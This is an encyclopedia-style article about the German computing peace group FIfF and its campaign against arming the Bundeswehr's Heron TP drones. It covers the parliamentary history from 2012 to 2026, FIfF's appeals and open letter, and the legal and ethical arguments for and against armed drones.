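# FIfF's opposition to armed drones for the German Bundeswehr

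## FIfF and Germany's decisions on armed drones

The Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF, "Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility") is a German association of people in computing who want to keep their field out of war. Since the early 2010s it has campaigned against arming the drones of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. It has mainly opposed arming the Heron TP, a large Israeli-built drone that Germany has leased since 2018. The Bundestag, the German parliament, argued for years over whether to arm the Heron TP, approved missiles for it in 2022, and was still voting on its weapons in November 2026.

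Computer scientists founded FIfF in 1984, while West Germans were arguing over new American nuclear missiles in their country. From the start, it was concerned with the link between computing and the military. *Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e. V.* (2026), its June 2026 entry in the Bundestag's public register of lobby groups (Lobbyregister), still lists the disarmament of computing in military applications among its aims, along with opposing surveillance and making working life more humane. FIfF is small and reported 700 members, all of them individuals. In 2025 it received between €50,000 and €60,000 in membership fees, between €10,000 and €20,000 in gifts, and no public grant above €10,000. It spent at most €10,000 on lobbying, which took up a tenth of one full-time post. FIfF works mostly through a quarterly journal, conferences, talks,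 expert opinions, and appeals that it signs with other peace groups.

Armed drones concern computer scientists partly because the aircraft is only one piece of the system. In *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020), the Defence Ministry (BMVg) counts the ground control station, the steering systems and the satellite link as parts of a drone system along with the aircraft. Much of that is software, networks and sensor data processing, the kind of work FIfF's members do. The association also promises in its register entry to warn the public about developments in its field that it considers harmful. It sees armed drones as a preliminary stage of weapons that choose their own targets, which would hand programmers a decision that a soldier now makes.

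### The Heron TP and its crew

Israel Aerospace Industries builds the Heron TP, and Airbus leases it to the Bundeswehr and operates it. According to Defense Magazine's *Killing with a joystick is bad* (2024), the drone is 13 metres long with a wingspan of 26 metres, can stay in the air for about 40 hours and can climb above commercial air traffic. The Bundeswehr reported a fleet of five aircraft and four ground control stations in 2024. The Heron TP can carry weapons, unlike the smaller Heron 1 that German troops used before it.

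The Heron TP usually carries sensors. Jennings (2026), in *ILA 2026*, lists daylight and infrared cameras, imaging radar and a laser designator, which marks a target so that a guided weapon can home in on it. Even an unarmed Heron TP can therefore mark targets for weapons fired by others.

Before Germany had bought any missiles, the BMVg set out how an armed mission would run. The crew, including a pilot and a sensor operator, sits in a ground station inside the area of operations and flies the drone above, for example, a German convoy. Radio and live video connect the crew to the troops below. When the sensors detect a hostile act, the crew reports it to a command post, where an officer watches the same pictures and checks them against the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers on that mission may use force. If the officer authorises the use of the weapon, the crew receives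 an order with a defined target. The commander of the troops on the ground then usually calls for the shot. The crew can check the aim point through an optical sensor in the missile, and the drone stays overhead afterwards to record the damage.

Outside self-defence, the ministry's principles require a military decision-maker, normally a staff officer or someone more senior, to authorise the use of weapons after consulting a legal adviser. The more likely civilian harm is, the more senior the decision-maker must be. In a multinational operation, a national representative, the "red card holder", can stop an attack. The ministry wrote that the crew can break off the use of the Heron TP's weapons, or change its parameters, at any time. These plans came from a ministry that wanted the weapons, and they show what the Bundeswehr intended, not how a German crew has behaved under pressure.

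By this description, the Heron TP would be an armed drone in the plain sense, an uncrewed aircraft whose weapons are fired by a person at a ground station. It flies home after firing. A loitering munition, often called a kamikaze drone, has a built-in warhead, searches for a target or waits near one, and destroys itself in the attack. In heise's *Heron TP drone*, the analyst Fabian Hinz traces one family of these munitions to a German design of the late 1980s for attacking enemy radar. The design never went into production in Germany, but it reached Israel, where engineers turned it into the Harpy.

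Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A loitering munition is autonomous if its software, rather than a person, picks the target. The BMVg insisted in 2020 that the Heron TP is not autonomous, because trained military staff control it at all times.

The German government (Bundesregierung) uses a narrower definition of autonomy, which matters for FIfF's arguments on the subject. In December 2022, *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, the government's reply to written questions from members of the far-right AfD party, sorted weapons into three groups. Fully autonomous weapons are, in its words, completely beyond human control. Weapons with autonomous functions can perform individual functions without a person, using artificial intelligence among other methods, but always inside a "framework of human control". Automated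 or partly automated weapons follow fixed if-then rules. The government rejected fully autonomous weapons, but said that the Bundeswehr already had automated weapons and should in future also have weapons with autonomous functions. A weapon that finds and strikes a target by itself, within limits that an officer set beforehand, could therefore count as autonomous under the ordinary definition and still be acceptable under the government's.

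### From the first call to the vote of 2022

In 2012, Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière called for armed drones for the Bundeswehr. He held that weapons are ethically neutral and that only their use can be right or wrong. Dahlmann (2020) disagrees in *Heron TP*, a paper for the Berlin institute Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik. She argues that a weapon shapes which options its owner sees, and that a state with armed drones may come to see every problem as one to solve with them. She adds that owning armed drones does not inevitably lead a state to break international law.

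The government chose the Heron TP as a stopgap until a European model, the Eurodrone, was ready. The American manufacturer General Atomics sued over the choice, which delayed the lease while the case was in court. By 2018 the governing parties, the conservative CDU and CSU and the social democratic SPD, had compromised in their coalition agreement: Germany would lease a drone that could carry weapons but would not yet buy the weapons. The Bundestag would decide on the weapons separately, after a detailed assessment under international law, constitutional law and ethics. It approved the lease that year. Shephard Media's *Germany green-lights Israel's use of Heron TP combat UAV on Hamas* gives the lease's value as $600 million over nine years.

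The bargain let the SPD say that it had not agreed to armed drones, while the Bundeswehr got an aircraft that needed only another vote, missiles and some training before it could be used as an armed drone. Critics of the lease had reason to think they had already lost the harder half of the decision. But the separate vote proved a real obstacle.

In the first half of 2020 the Defence Ministry held a series of public events on arming drones, and on 3 July it sent its report to the Bundestag. The ministry called arming them urgently necessary, chiefly to protect soldiers on missions abroad. It acknowledged that critics had asked whether drones were another step towards automating military action, and replied that people would always decide on the use of the weapons. A parliamentary hearing followed in October. The ministry then sent a purchase request to the Finance Ministry, headed by the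 SPD politician Olaf Scholz, which had to pass it on to the Bundestag's committees. In December 2020 the SPD refused its consent, and the request went no further. Defense Magazine quotes one argument from opponents, that only an "extremely thin" line separates defending soldiers' lives from "killing with a joystick".

The refusal lasted about sixteen months. After the election of September 2021, the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the liberal FDP, and the three parties agreed to allow armed drones under restrictive conditions. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 6 April, the Bundestag's budget committee, which must approve any defence contract above €25 million, cleared the purchase. Jennings (2022) reports that the Bundeswehr announced the approval the same day and put the cost of arming the Heron TP at around €150 million.

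Germany bought 140 air-to-ground missiles, to be carried by five drones, but some later accounts misreport the purchase. Defense Magazine opens its article by saying that a committee had cleared the purchase of 140 armed drones for $165 million. Further down, the same article gives the purchase as 140 air-to-ground missiles for €152.6 million, the same sum in euros. *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig* (Frei, 2022), a press release that the CDU/CSU group's parliamentary manager issued on the day of the vote, also refers to 140 missiles for the Bundeswehr's drones. AFP, in a report on SpaceWar, said that 60 of the missiles were for training and 80 for operations, with delivery expected within two years.

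Under the conditions of the approval, crews would have to work from the area of operations, and the ministry would have to draw up binding rules of use for two Bundestag committees to approve (Overt Defense, *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement*, 2022). Any use in combat would also need parliament's explicit consent (Nienaber, 2022). Frei welcomed the missiles but called the conditions a declaration of mistrust towards the Bundeswehr.

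The reasons for arming had shifted too. In 2020 the ministry had cited camps in Afghanistan and convoys in Mali. In the April 2022 position paper seen by AFP, it cited Russia's attack and the changed security situation in Europe. Dahlmann had pointed out two years earlier that the Heron TP is slow and easy to shoot down, which makes it less useful against an enemy with comparable forces. The invasion therefore explains the political shift much better than it explains the choice to arm the Heron TP.

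### Whether the drones now carry weapons

In December 2022 the German government expected a first armed capability by the middle of 2024. A Heron TP made its first flight in German airspace on 15 May 2024, unarmed, from Jagel in the far north, as Jennings reports in *Heron TP makes maiden German flight*. The Bundeswehr had previously kept the drones at the Tel Nof air base in Israel. In July 2024 Defense Magazine reported that the fleet still could not be used in combat because the ministry had not produced the rules of use. Ingo Gädechens, a CDU member of the Bundestag, had asked about the rules several times, and the government kept replying that its departments were still coordinating the text. Gädechens complained that "absolutely nothing is happening."

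As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any German Heron TP flies with weapons, and most of what is known suggests that they fly unarmed. *German Heron TP* (2026), a data sheet from the lead contractor, Airbus, presents the aircraft as a reconnaissance system. When the air force showed it at the Berlin air show in June 2026, Jennings described its cameras, radar and communications and mentioned no missiles. DefenseMirror's *Germany Clears New Assault Rifles, F-35 Missiles, Drones, Heavy Transport Procurement* refers to Germany's "armed Heron TP drones". This is weak evidence, because the phrase appears in passing in an item about flight hours, and the writer may have meant drones that Germany had decided to arm.

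The most recent decision is consistent with this. On 4 November 2026 the budget committee considered seven Bundeswehr purchases, including a supplementary purchase called "PAYLOAD 1", about which CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026) could find no further details. The committee dropped one item, a missile for helicopters, and approved the other six. A day later CPM Defence Network's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt 6 weitere Beschaffungsvorhaben* (2026) listed the six. Five match items on the published agenda, and the sixth is a supplementary purchase for arming the Heron TP, so PAYLOAD 1 was almost certainly that purchase. Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026) also lists Heron TP weapons among the projects. A photo caption in the CPM report says the drone "should from now on" be usable with weapons as well, which suggests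 that it was not already carrying them.

It remains unclear how far along the work is. The Bundeswehr may well have had missiles in storage for some time, since delivery was due by 2024 and the details are secret. In 2020 the BMVg estimated that it would take at least one year from purchase to first readiness and at least two to full readiness, including certification, a legal review of the weapon and crew training. Counting from April 2022, both periods have long passed. In 2024 the obstacle was the missing rules, and CPM Defence Network's report on the new purchase does not mention whether the committees have approved any since.

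Germany is also expanding its Heron TP fleet. Militarnyi's *Germany Plans to Buy Israeli Heron TP Drones* described a plan to buy three more aircraft, for a total of eight, with six at Jagel and two in Israel. The budget committee approved additional Heron TPs in September 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *Germany Approves Procurement of Patriot Missiles, Israeli Heron TP Drones* (2025). Loitering munitions, a different type of armed drone, will probably enter service with the Bundeswehr first. The committee cleared them in February 2026, as dpa reported in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), and Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, expects the first of them before the end of December. The Heron TP is still meant as a stopgap. The Bundesregierung last set out the timetable in 2022, when it planned to replace the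 Heron TP with 21 Eurodrones in 2032 and to ask the Bundestag for their weapons in 2027 or 2028.

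## FIfF's statements and its allies in the campaign

FIfF seldom acted alone against armed drones. In 2013 it co-signed a peace network's appeal, in 2021 it reprinted another that came mainly from researchers in Oxford, and in 2024 it issued a statement with two other groups. Of its main texts on the subject, only the open letter to the Bundestag in autumn 2020 was FIfF's alone.

### Signing the 2013 appeal

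In spring 2013, FIfF printed "Keine Kampfdrohnen!" ("No combat drones!"), the appeal of the German campaign network Drohnen-Kampagne, in its quarterly journal, FIfF-Kommunikation. Beside it was a short article, *Cyberpeace* (2013), in which FIfF named itself as a co-signatory. By 24 April, 130 groups supported the appeal. They asked the German government and the Bundestag to stop buying, producing and developing armed drones and to work for a worldwide ban.

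One of the five reasons the peace groups gave in their appeal was that combat drones would encourage the development of autonomous "killer robots". Seven years later, FIfF made a similar argument to the Bundestag in its own words, saying that armed drones are a preliminary stage of autonomous ones. The appeal does not show whether the idea came from FIfF or from one of the other groups.

In the same article FIfF announced that it would revive its working group RUIN, short for "Rüstung und Informatik" (arms and computing), with a first meeting in Bremen. It also devoted that year's conference to peace. On 23 April the Drohnen-Kampagne wrote an open letter to the British ambassador in Berlin in support of protests against drones in Britain. The Berlin civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst published the letter as *Ground the Drones* (2013).

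That December, peace activists, civil rights campaigners and parliamentarians from several countries met in Berlin with Medea Benjamin, co-founder of the American peace group CODEPINK. One result was a declaration, "Ban Weaponized Drones!", dated 12 December. It repeats most of the German appeal but addresses its demands to all governments. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Anti-Drohnen Bewegung formiert sich in Europa* (2013) lists 37 people who had approved it, among them Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski for FIfF. The list also includes Ute Finckh-Krämer, an SPD member of the Bundestag, Andrej Hunko, a member for the Left Party, and an assistant to a Green member. The campaign thus had early contacts in three parliamentary groups, but the governing CDU/CSU refused to meet Benjamin.

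In its own next appeal, *Frau von der Leyen, verzichten Sie auf Cyberwaffen für die Bundeswehr!* (2015), FIfF called on the government and the Bundestag to give up cyberweapons and seek an international ban on them.

### The open letter of 2020

Peace organisations, networks and campaigns founded the Arbeitskreis gegen bewaffnete Drohnen (working group against armed drones) in 2019. By autumn 2020 FIfF was working in it with ten other organisations. On 16 September the working group held an online hearing against armed drones, before the Bundestag's defence committee held its own on 5 October.

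Campaigners had reason to want their own forum. Die Linke im Bundestag (2020), the Left Party's parliamentary group, dismissed the Defence Ministry's series of public events as an "alibi event". The group acknowledged that the ministry had invited critical members of parliament, but objected to its treatment of peace groups.

Hans-Jörg Kreowski, who signed the open letter for FIfF's board, set out the working group's four demands in an article in FIfF-Kommunikation:

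- no arming of the leased Heron TP
- "stop" Ramstein, the American air base in Germany that relays signals for US drone operations
- an end to the development of the Eurodrone
- a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

FIfF adopted all four. They reach well beyond the decision then before the Bundestag, which was only about weapons for five leased aircraft.

The open letter, printed after the article, is narrower in scope. Kreowski addressed it to all members of the Bundestag, asking opponents of arming to stand by their "no" and those leaning towards approval to reconsider. He disputed that the drones were needed to protect soldiers, pointed to the harm to civilians, and called armed drones a "Vorstufe" (preliminary stage) of autonomous ones. He ended by asking members to work for a ban on armed drones and, even more urgently, on autonomous weapons.

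The printed letter is undated. Kreowski's article discusses the hearing of 5 October and treats the SPD's decision as still open, which places the letter in autumn 2020, before the party refused its consent in December. The only clue to the exact day is the number 111120, possibly for 11 November 2020, in the web address of a file on FIfF's site. This is weak evidence because the file contains an appeal from a year later, *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021).

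In the article, Kreowski wrote that the SPD was about to give way, which would create a majority for arming the drones, and that its conditions seemed to be only an alibi. Others had seen the party the same way since the summer. According to *iron will for unmanned air strikes* (2020), Gabriela Heinrich, a deputy leader of the SPD's parliamentary group, had agreed to arming the drones at the end of June, and the party's members on the defence committee had then set out conditions.

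Several of FIfF's allies approached the SPD or the Bundestag more directly in the weeks before the refusal:

- Marius Pletsch of the DFG-VK, a German pacifist organisation, spoke about the purchase on 9 December to DL21, a forum of the SPD's left wing. The slides are in Pletsch (2020), *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen*.
- Attac (2020), the anti-globalisation network, publicised letters to the Bundestag from Lisa Ling and Cian Westmoreland, two veterans of the American drone programme.

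Lebenshaus Schwäbische Alb's *Appell an die SPD-Bundestagsabgeordneten* is an undated appeal to the SPD's members of parliament to vote against arming drones. Its lead signatories include Frank Werneke, head of the large service-sector union ver.di, but none of them signed for FIfF. Social Democrats probably found a union leader harder to ignore than an association of 700 computer scientists.

### The appeal to the coalition negotiators

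The SPD's refusal was a success for the campaign, though the campaign knew it might not last. Drohnen-Kampagne (2021) advertised a series of online events that March by describing the "provisional 'no'" as an encouragement to people in other countries. In April the working group turned to the Eurodrone and asked members of the Bundestag not to fund its development. The doctors' peace organisation IPPNW issued the statement making this request, which Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Verzicht auf Aufrüstung* reproduces. The statement quotes IPPNW's chair, Susanne Grabenhorst, and does not mention FIfF.

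After the election of September 2021, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP negotiated a coalition. On 1 November, researchers in artificial intelligence and computer science published an appeal to the three parties' leaders and negotiators, and to the German public. They asked for an end to arming the Bundeswehr's drones, an immediate halt to the spread of armed drones, and a ban on both armed drones and autonomous weapons. Their main argument was that a modern armed drone is one software update away from full autonomy.

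FIfF published this appeal on its website and in its journal but was not its main initiator. FIfF-Kommunikation (2021) states in an introductory note that the initiative came mainly from researchers at the University of Oxford and that several FIfF members were among the first signatories. They signed as individuals. The note ends with the hope that the appeal would do some good, but the three parties still agreed to allow armed drones under conditions.

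### From drones to war with AI

The working group held another online hearing, "Krieg mit Künstlicher Intelligenz" ("War with artificial intelligence"), on 10 March 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine two weeks earlier, and the budget committee approved the missiles for the Heron TP four weeks later. Christian Heck and Kreowski opened the hearing for FIfF, and Aaron Lye, also of FIfF, gave one of the eight seven-minute talks, on AI in future air combat. Heck and Kreowski's report, *Bericht über das Online-Hearing "Krieg mit Künstlicher Intelligenz" am 10. März 2022*, gives the number of participants as 90.

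The programme also shows how the groups were connected. Jakob Foerster spoke for AIScientists4Peace about the "short step" from armed drones to autonomous lethal weapons. The 2021 appeal had its website under that group's name. Pletsch spoke about soldiers and machines working as a team. Two speakers came from the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an organisation that links critical peace research with the peace movement. Armed drones had become one example within a wider subject, and other talks covered arms control, Silicon Valley and women campaigning against autonomous weapons in the global South.

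That shift went further in 2024. In early April the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army was using a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected Hamas fighters. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them until they entered their homes, where the army bombed them, often at night and with their families present. On 29 April FIfF, the working group and IMI responded with a joint statement, *Targeted ? Killing* (2024). They demanded that targeted killing with the help of systems such as Lavender be outlawed as a war crime, but did not address the demand to a specific government or body.

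The three groups relied on Abraham's interviews with Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers, who said that officers had checked random samples of several hundred targets and found Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The groups concluded that one in ten people marked for killing was not a fighter in Hamas's military wing, but noted that outsiders did not know how the checks had been done. They compared Lavender's targeting with American drone strikes on people whom analysts had picked out by their phones or behaviour. They argued that the same deadly errors had persisted for 15 years despite great advances in AI, and that soldiers could not hand responsibility for killing to a machine.

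The statement mentions the Heron TP only briefly. The groups wrote that the 2022 approval had disregarded the coalition's promise to arm drones only under binding and transparent conditions, and had excluded civil society. The first charge goes too far, since the approval did come with conditions. But the required rules of use were still missing two years later, so the groups had reason to doubt the promise.

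FIfF has kept the subject on its agenda since then, though mostly as part of its wider work on AI and war. In late November 2026 the menu of FIfF's website still listed the working group and a topic page on armed drones. It listed no drone-related activity dated 2025, but the menu is a selection and FIfF may have done more. At FIfF's conference in Berlin on 30 October 2026, Kreowski co-moderated a session of short talks. FIfF (2026) announced one by Jennifer Menninger on efforts to regulate autonomous weapons and another by Rainer Rehak on AI target selection in Gaza.

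None of these FIfF texts deals with the loitering munitions that the Bundestag's budget committee cleared in February 2026, and no separate FIfF statement on them was found. Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, one of FIfF's allies from 2013, objected in *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026) that the Bundeswehr now wanted drones that "must kill", because they are not meant to return.

### What influence FIfF had

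There is no direct evidence that FIfF changed a vote in the Bundestag. The SPD refused its consent within weeks of FIfF's open letter, which is consistent with influence, but the party was divided and was hearing from many people that autumn. Carnegie Endowment (2021) reports that Fritz Felgentreu, the defence spokesman of the SPD's parliamentary group, had supported arming the drones and resigned in protest.

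Norbert Walter-Borjans, then one of the SPD's two leaders, justified the refusal by saying that the debate so far had been insufficient and that the line between protecting soldiers and "killing with a joystick" was too thin. The first reason resembles Kreowski's complaint that the promised legal and ethical assessment had taken place in "homeopathic doses" at most. But the Left Party had made much the same complaint, and the 2018 coalition agreement had itself promised a detailed assessment, so the SPD did not need FIfF to point out that it was missing.

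FIfF's most distinctive argument, that armed drones could be a first step towards autonomous weapons, is no easier to trace. Dahlmann gave the same warning in September 2020, in a paper for a research institute that advises the Bundestag and the government. A member of parliament who used the argument that autumn could have taken it from that paper, from FIfF or from any of the groups that had signed the 2013 appeal.

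Research on the debate does not single out FIfF either. For her University of Hamburg dissertation, *To Procure or Not to Procure*, Polle (2026) analysed more than 500 parliamentary documents, mainly from 2009 to 2019, to find out how armed drones became a political option despite strong opposition. In her summary, she points to the gradual normalisation of drones, a lack of new arguments, changed party positions and outside events, and names no campaign group. The lack of new arguments is awkward for the campaign, whose December 2013 declaration largely repeated its appeal from that spring.

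*#DrohnenDebatte2022*, a poster by Albrecht and Schmitz (2023) at the German Aerospace Center, uses discourse network analysis to map which participants in the debate shared which arguments. It compares May 2020 to February 2022 with the four months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and highlights a changed perception of threat and a shift in the debate. Its text names no participants, so it does not show whether FIfF belonged to the network. Behörden Spiegel (2025), a publication for the public sector, similarly reports that ethical concerns prolonged the dispute and that the war in Ukraine ended it.

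The campaigners' view of their success changed over the years. In December 2013 the participants in the Berlin meeting claimed a "first -- and quite promising -- success", because public debate had put the government's plans in doubt. The Bundestag did not approve the missiles until more than eight years later. The peace movement as a whole may well have contributed to that delay, though FIfF's share cannot be determined. In March 2026 Aktion Freiheit statt Angst wrote that even its demonstrations with quilts commemorating children killed by American drones had had no lasting effect on policy.

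## Protection, law and civilian harm: FIfF's objections and the case for arming

By the time FIfF wrote to the Bundestag in autumn 2020, both sides had been repeating themselves for years. In June 2020, Franke and Scheidt wrote in *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte* that no new arguments were coming in, and that Germany would have no evidence of its own until the Bundeswehr used armed drones. Without German evidence, people argued from Afghanistan and from what the Americans and British had done. Ulrike Franke works at the European Council on Foreign Relations and Sophie Scheidt at GIDS, a think tank at the Bundeswehr's staff college in Hamburg, which published the paper as the two authors' own view.

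### The case for arming

Supporters first argue that armed drones could protect patrols under fire. In the later years of the Afghan mission, no German patrol left camp without a surveillance drone. Its crew could warn the soldiers of a roadblock or a suspected bomb and, in a firefight, tell them where the attackers were, but could do nothing more to help. According to Franke's *Drohnenkrieg* (Internationale Politik, 2021), the Bundeswehr's wish for armed drones arose from this experience. Fighter jets are often unavailable and cannot stay long, while a drone can follow a patrol for up to 30 hours. American armed drones helped German soldiers in Afghanistan at least twice.

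Supporters also expect armed drones to spare civilians. A crew that has watched a place for hours should know more about who is there than a pilot who flies past at speed. BMVg's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020) lists among the advantages a better ability to tell civilians from combatants, especially in towns. The size of the weapon matters too. Franke and Scheidt explain that the standard bomb for air support weighs 250 kilograms and is too powerful for most situations. Commanders sometimes accept the harm to bystanders because the troops would otherwise get no help. The Bundeswehr says it chose the Heron TP mainly because it can carry smaller weapons.

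The ministry made the same point in its answers to questions from an online chat, BMVg's *Offene Fragen aus dem LiveChat zur #Drohnendebatte2020 am 18. Mai 2020* (2020). It wanted a missile whose effect could range from a warning shot that destroys nothing to a direct hit. One participant asked whether an unarmed drone would have been enough to prevent the Kunduz airstrike of September 2009, when a German officer called in American jets to bomb two fuel tankers, killing many civilians. The ministry agreed that a surveillance drone already gives a better picture, but said that an armed one also allows a fast response with a smaller weapon than a jet would use.

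The rest of the case for arming is about rules. The coalition agreement of 2018 rejected killings that violate international law, and the Bundestag has to approve every armed mission abroad. The government could not avoid this requirement by flying the drones from Germany, because it depends on where the weapon takes effect. SWP (2020) found that the ministry's principles of use took up demands from the SPD, but most of them had already applied to the Bundeswehr's unarmed drones and other aircraft.

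In *Bewaffnete Drohnen* (2020), the GIDS professors Bayer and Meißner go further than Franke and Scheidt, arguing that almost every objection to armed drones applies equally to artillery, missiles or manned aircraft. This is hard to answer for anyone who accepts that a jet may bomb attackers to save a patrol, because they must then explain why a drone may not fire a smaller missile to save the same patrol.

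### Whether German soldiers needed the protection

FIfF called the protection argument "fadenscheinig" (threadbare). Kreowski wrote in the open letter that if soldiers abroad were unprotected, all such missions would be irresponsible. He added that, according to FIfF's information, the Bundeswehr had lost no soldiers to enemy action in the past ten years. In the accompanying article he made the same claim without attributing it to FIfF's information.

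The claim is wrong. The government's list of the dead, in the Bundestag's *Tote bei Auslandseinsätzen* (2019), includes eight German soldiers killed by attackers in Afghanistan during those ten years. Seven died between February and June 2011, all in what the list calls suicide attacks, and one was killed by enemy action in Baghlan province on 4 May 2013. Another soldier was killed on 7 October 2010, around the start of FIfF's ten-year period. FIfF could have checked this, since the list had been public for more than a year and the Left Party, which also opposed armed drones, had requested it. Afghanistan was still violent in 2013. In the week of the Baghlan death, BMVg's *Aktuelle Lage in den Einsatzgebieten der Bundeswehr* (2013) recorded almost 550 security incidents across the country and eleven deaths among soldiers in the NATO-led force.

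The mistake damages FIfF's credibility more than its argument, because the claim would have been right if FIfF had written "seven years". The list contains 37 deaths from enemy action or suicide attacks up to May 2013. The Bundeswehr still gave 37 as the total killed in battles or attacks when it updated its figures in March 2026, so by then no German soldier on a mission had died that way in nearly thirteen years.

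The deaths of 2011 also fit the supporters' case poorly. A drone with missiles is useful in a firefight in which the crew can see who is shooting, but much less useful against a suicide bomber whom nobody has recognised. The list gives only a date, a place and a cause, so it cannot show whether an armed drone would have saved anyone.

Still, years without deaths do not prove that the next mission will be as safe, and the ministry argued that it does not buy weapons for just one mission. Franke and Scheidt describe the protective effect as undisputed in principle. They say the disagreement is over whether the missions of the time needed armed drones and whether allies already supplied them. The ministry replied to the second point that Germany, as one of NATO's largest members, could not rely permanently on others for what it did not want to buy itself. Kreowski also asked how many attacks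 five drones in two places could stop. The ministry did plan for five aircraft and at most two areas of operation, so most German soldiers abroad might have had no armed drone nearby.

### Civilian deaths and life under the drones

FIfF also objected that states had used armed drones thousands of times, carrying out many extralegal killings and causing thousands of civilian deaths, both in violation of the law of war. FIfF had good support for its claim about the killings. Franke and Scheidt, who favour neither side outright, report that most international lawyers consider the American practice of targeted killing outside war zones illegal.

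The number of civilian dead is harder to check. Franke and Scheidt cite the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's estimate that American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had killed between 4,732 and 6,825 people, an unknown number of them civilians. Others dispute this estimate, which excludes Afghanistan. Thousands of civilian deaths worldwide are plausible, but the estimate does not establish them. BMVg's *Bewaffnete Drohnen* (2020), slides that the lawyer and peace activist Peter Becker prepared for a ministry panel, cites a count from the NATO-led force's press releases of 3,873 people killed in Afghanistan, only 174 of them "leaders". Becker concludes that over 80 per cent of the dead had no part in the fighting. That does not follow, because a person can fight without being a leader. Becker also does not show that drones killed the people counted.

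FIfF also overstated its legal argument. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so civilian deaths do not in themselves violate it.

The best reply is that FIfF blamed the aircraft for what governments had done with it. Franke and Scheidt name four reasons why a drone strike kills civilians: a technical failure, bad information, an unexpected event, or a decision to accept the deaths. They find hardly any known cases of technical failure, and see no reason why bad information or unexpected events should be worse with drones than with other aircraft. The decision to accept deaths depends on policy. They write that Britain, which aimed for no civilian casualties in Afghanistan, killed far fewer civilians per mission than the United States did in Pakistan. A year later Franke said only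 that this seems to be so, and that the data are too poor for a general comparison of drones with manned aircraft.

This reply only partly answers FIfF's objection. Kreowski had granted that Germany did not intend to use drones as the Americans had, but he doubted that it could avoid civilian deaths, given where the drones would fly. The BMVg acknowledged the difficulty in its chat answers: many opponents wear no uniform and hide their weapons, and a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection. The ministry's remedy was longer observation. FIfF also objected, on a point closer to its own field, that crews base their decisions on automatically processed images whose meaning is far from clear. Four former American drone operators made a similar complaint to President Obama in 2015, writing, in Becker's summary, that the technology gave a false sense of certainty about what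 was happening on the ground. Longer observation helps little if the crew misreads what it sees. Supporters can fairly answer that bad information endangers civilians in any air strike, but this shows only that drones are no worse than jets, whereas the ministry had claimed that they were better.

FIfF also described drones circling for hours over inhabited areas as permanent psychological terror for the people below. Bayer and Meißner accept that the presence and noise of drones can traumatise civilians, but doubt that artillery, bombing or street fighting traumatises them much less. That comparison works where there would be fighting anyway, but less well for a village where the only military activity is a drone passing overhead every day. But Germany was already flying unarmed drones over Afghanistan and Mali, and people on the ground may not have been able to tell them from armed ones.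 Arming them would have given people more reason to be afraid, though it would not necessarily have meant more flights.

The claim that drone operations strain crews has the most research behind it, though that research is thin and mostly American. Early studies found heavy psychological pressure and post-traumatic stress among American drone crews, possibly more often than among pilots of manned aircraft. A pilot who had flown both kinds told Franke that after ten minutes of following a man, "you have a feeling for him", whereas a Tornado pilot has three seconds to recognise the target. Franke cautions that American crews were short of staff and worked from bases in the United States. German crews would live in camp with the soldiers they protected, which might help them or add the ordinary strain of a deployment. British crews in Afghanistan fired on only 7 per cent of their flights, so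 crews would not fire on most shifts.

### What the lawyers said, and what the law leaves open

The defence committee's hearing on 5 October 2020 was meant to supply the legal and ethical assessment that the coalition had promised. Christian Marxsen, who led a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg, submitted a written statement titled *Völkerrechtliche, verfassungsrechtliche und ethische Bewertung einer möglichen Bewaffnung ferngeführter, unbemannter Luftfahrzeugsysteme*. He considered only drones that people control, and found that neither international law nor the German constitution generally bans buying or using armed drones, and that a state can use them without violating the law of war.

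He also rejected supporters' claim that the state's duty to protect its soldiers obliges it to buy armed drones. That duty leaves the government wide discretion over the means. It is also a weak basis for demanding armed drones in particular, since a missile protects one person by attacking another, unlike protective equipment such as a helmet or an armoured vehicle.

Supporters could quote the first finding to show that an armed Heron TP would not be illegal in itself, but it does not make any particular strike lawful. Germany would first need a legal basis for using force in the country, such as a Security Council mandate or a valid claim of self-defence. The crew would then have to aim at a lawful target and keep the expected civilian harm in proportion. The law of war also does not apply everywhere in a country with a conflict. Marxsen gives the example of a patrol crossing an area where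 there is no fighting. Human rights law may apply there instead, and it allows much less killing, so the same strike on an armed man could be lawful in one area and unlawful in another.

Marxsen concluded that the legal considerations spoke against arming the drones. His main reason was that Germany had already broken the ban on the use of force, in his view most recently with its mission in Syria from 2015, and that armed drones would make further such missions easier. Other lawyers disagree about Syria, and Marxsen notes that the Bundestag's research service came to the opposite view. His second reason, which is less disputable, rests on two court rulings. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2019 that it could not generally review whether a mission abroad complied with international law, and the Federal Court of Justice ruled after Kunduz that people injured in German military operations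 could not claim state compensation in German courts. If the Bundestag approved armed drones, he wanted it to create an independent body that victims could turn to.

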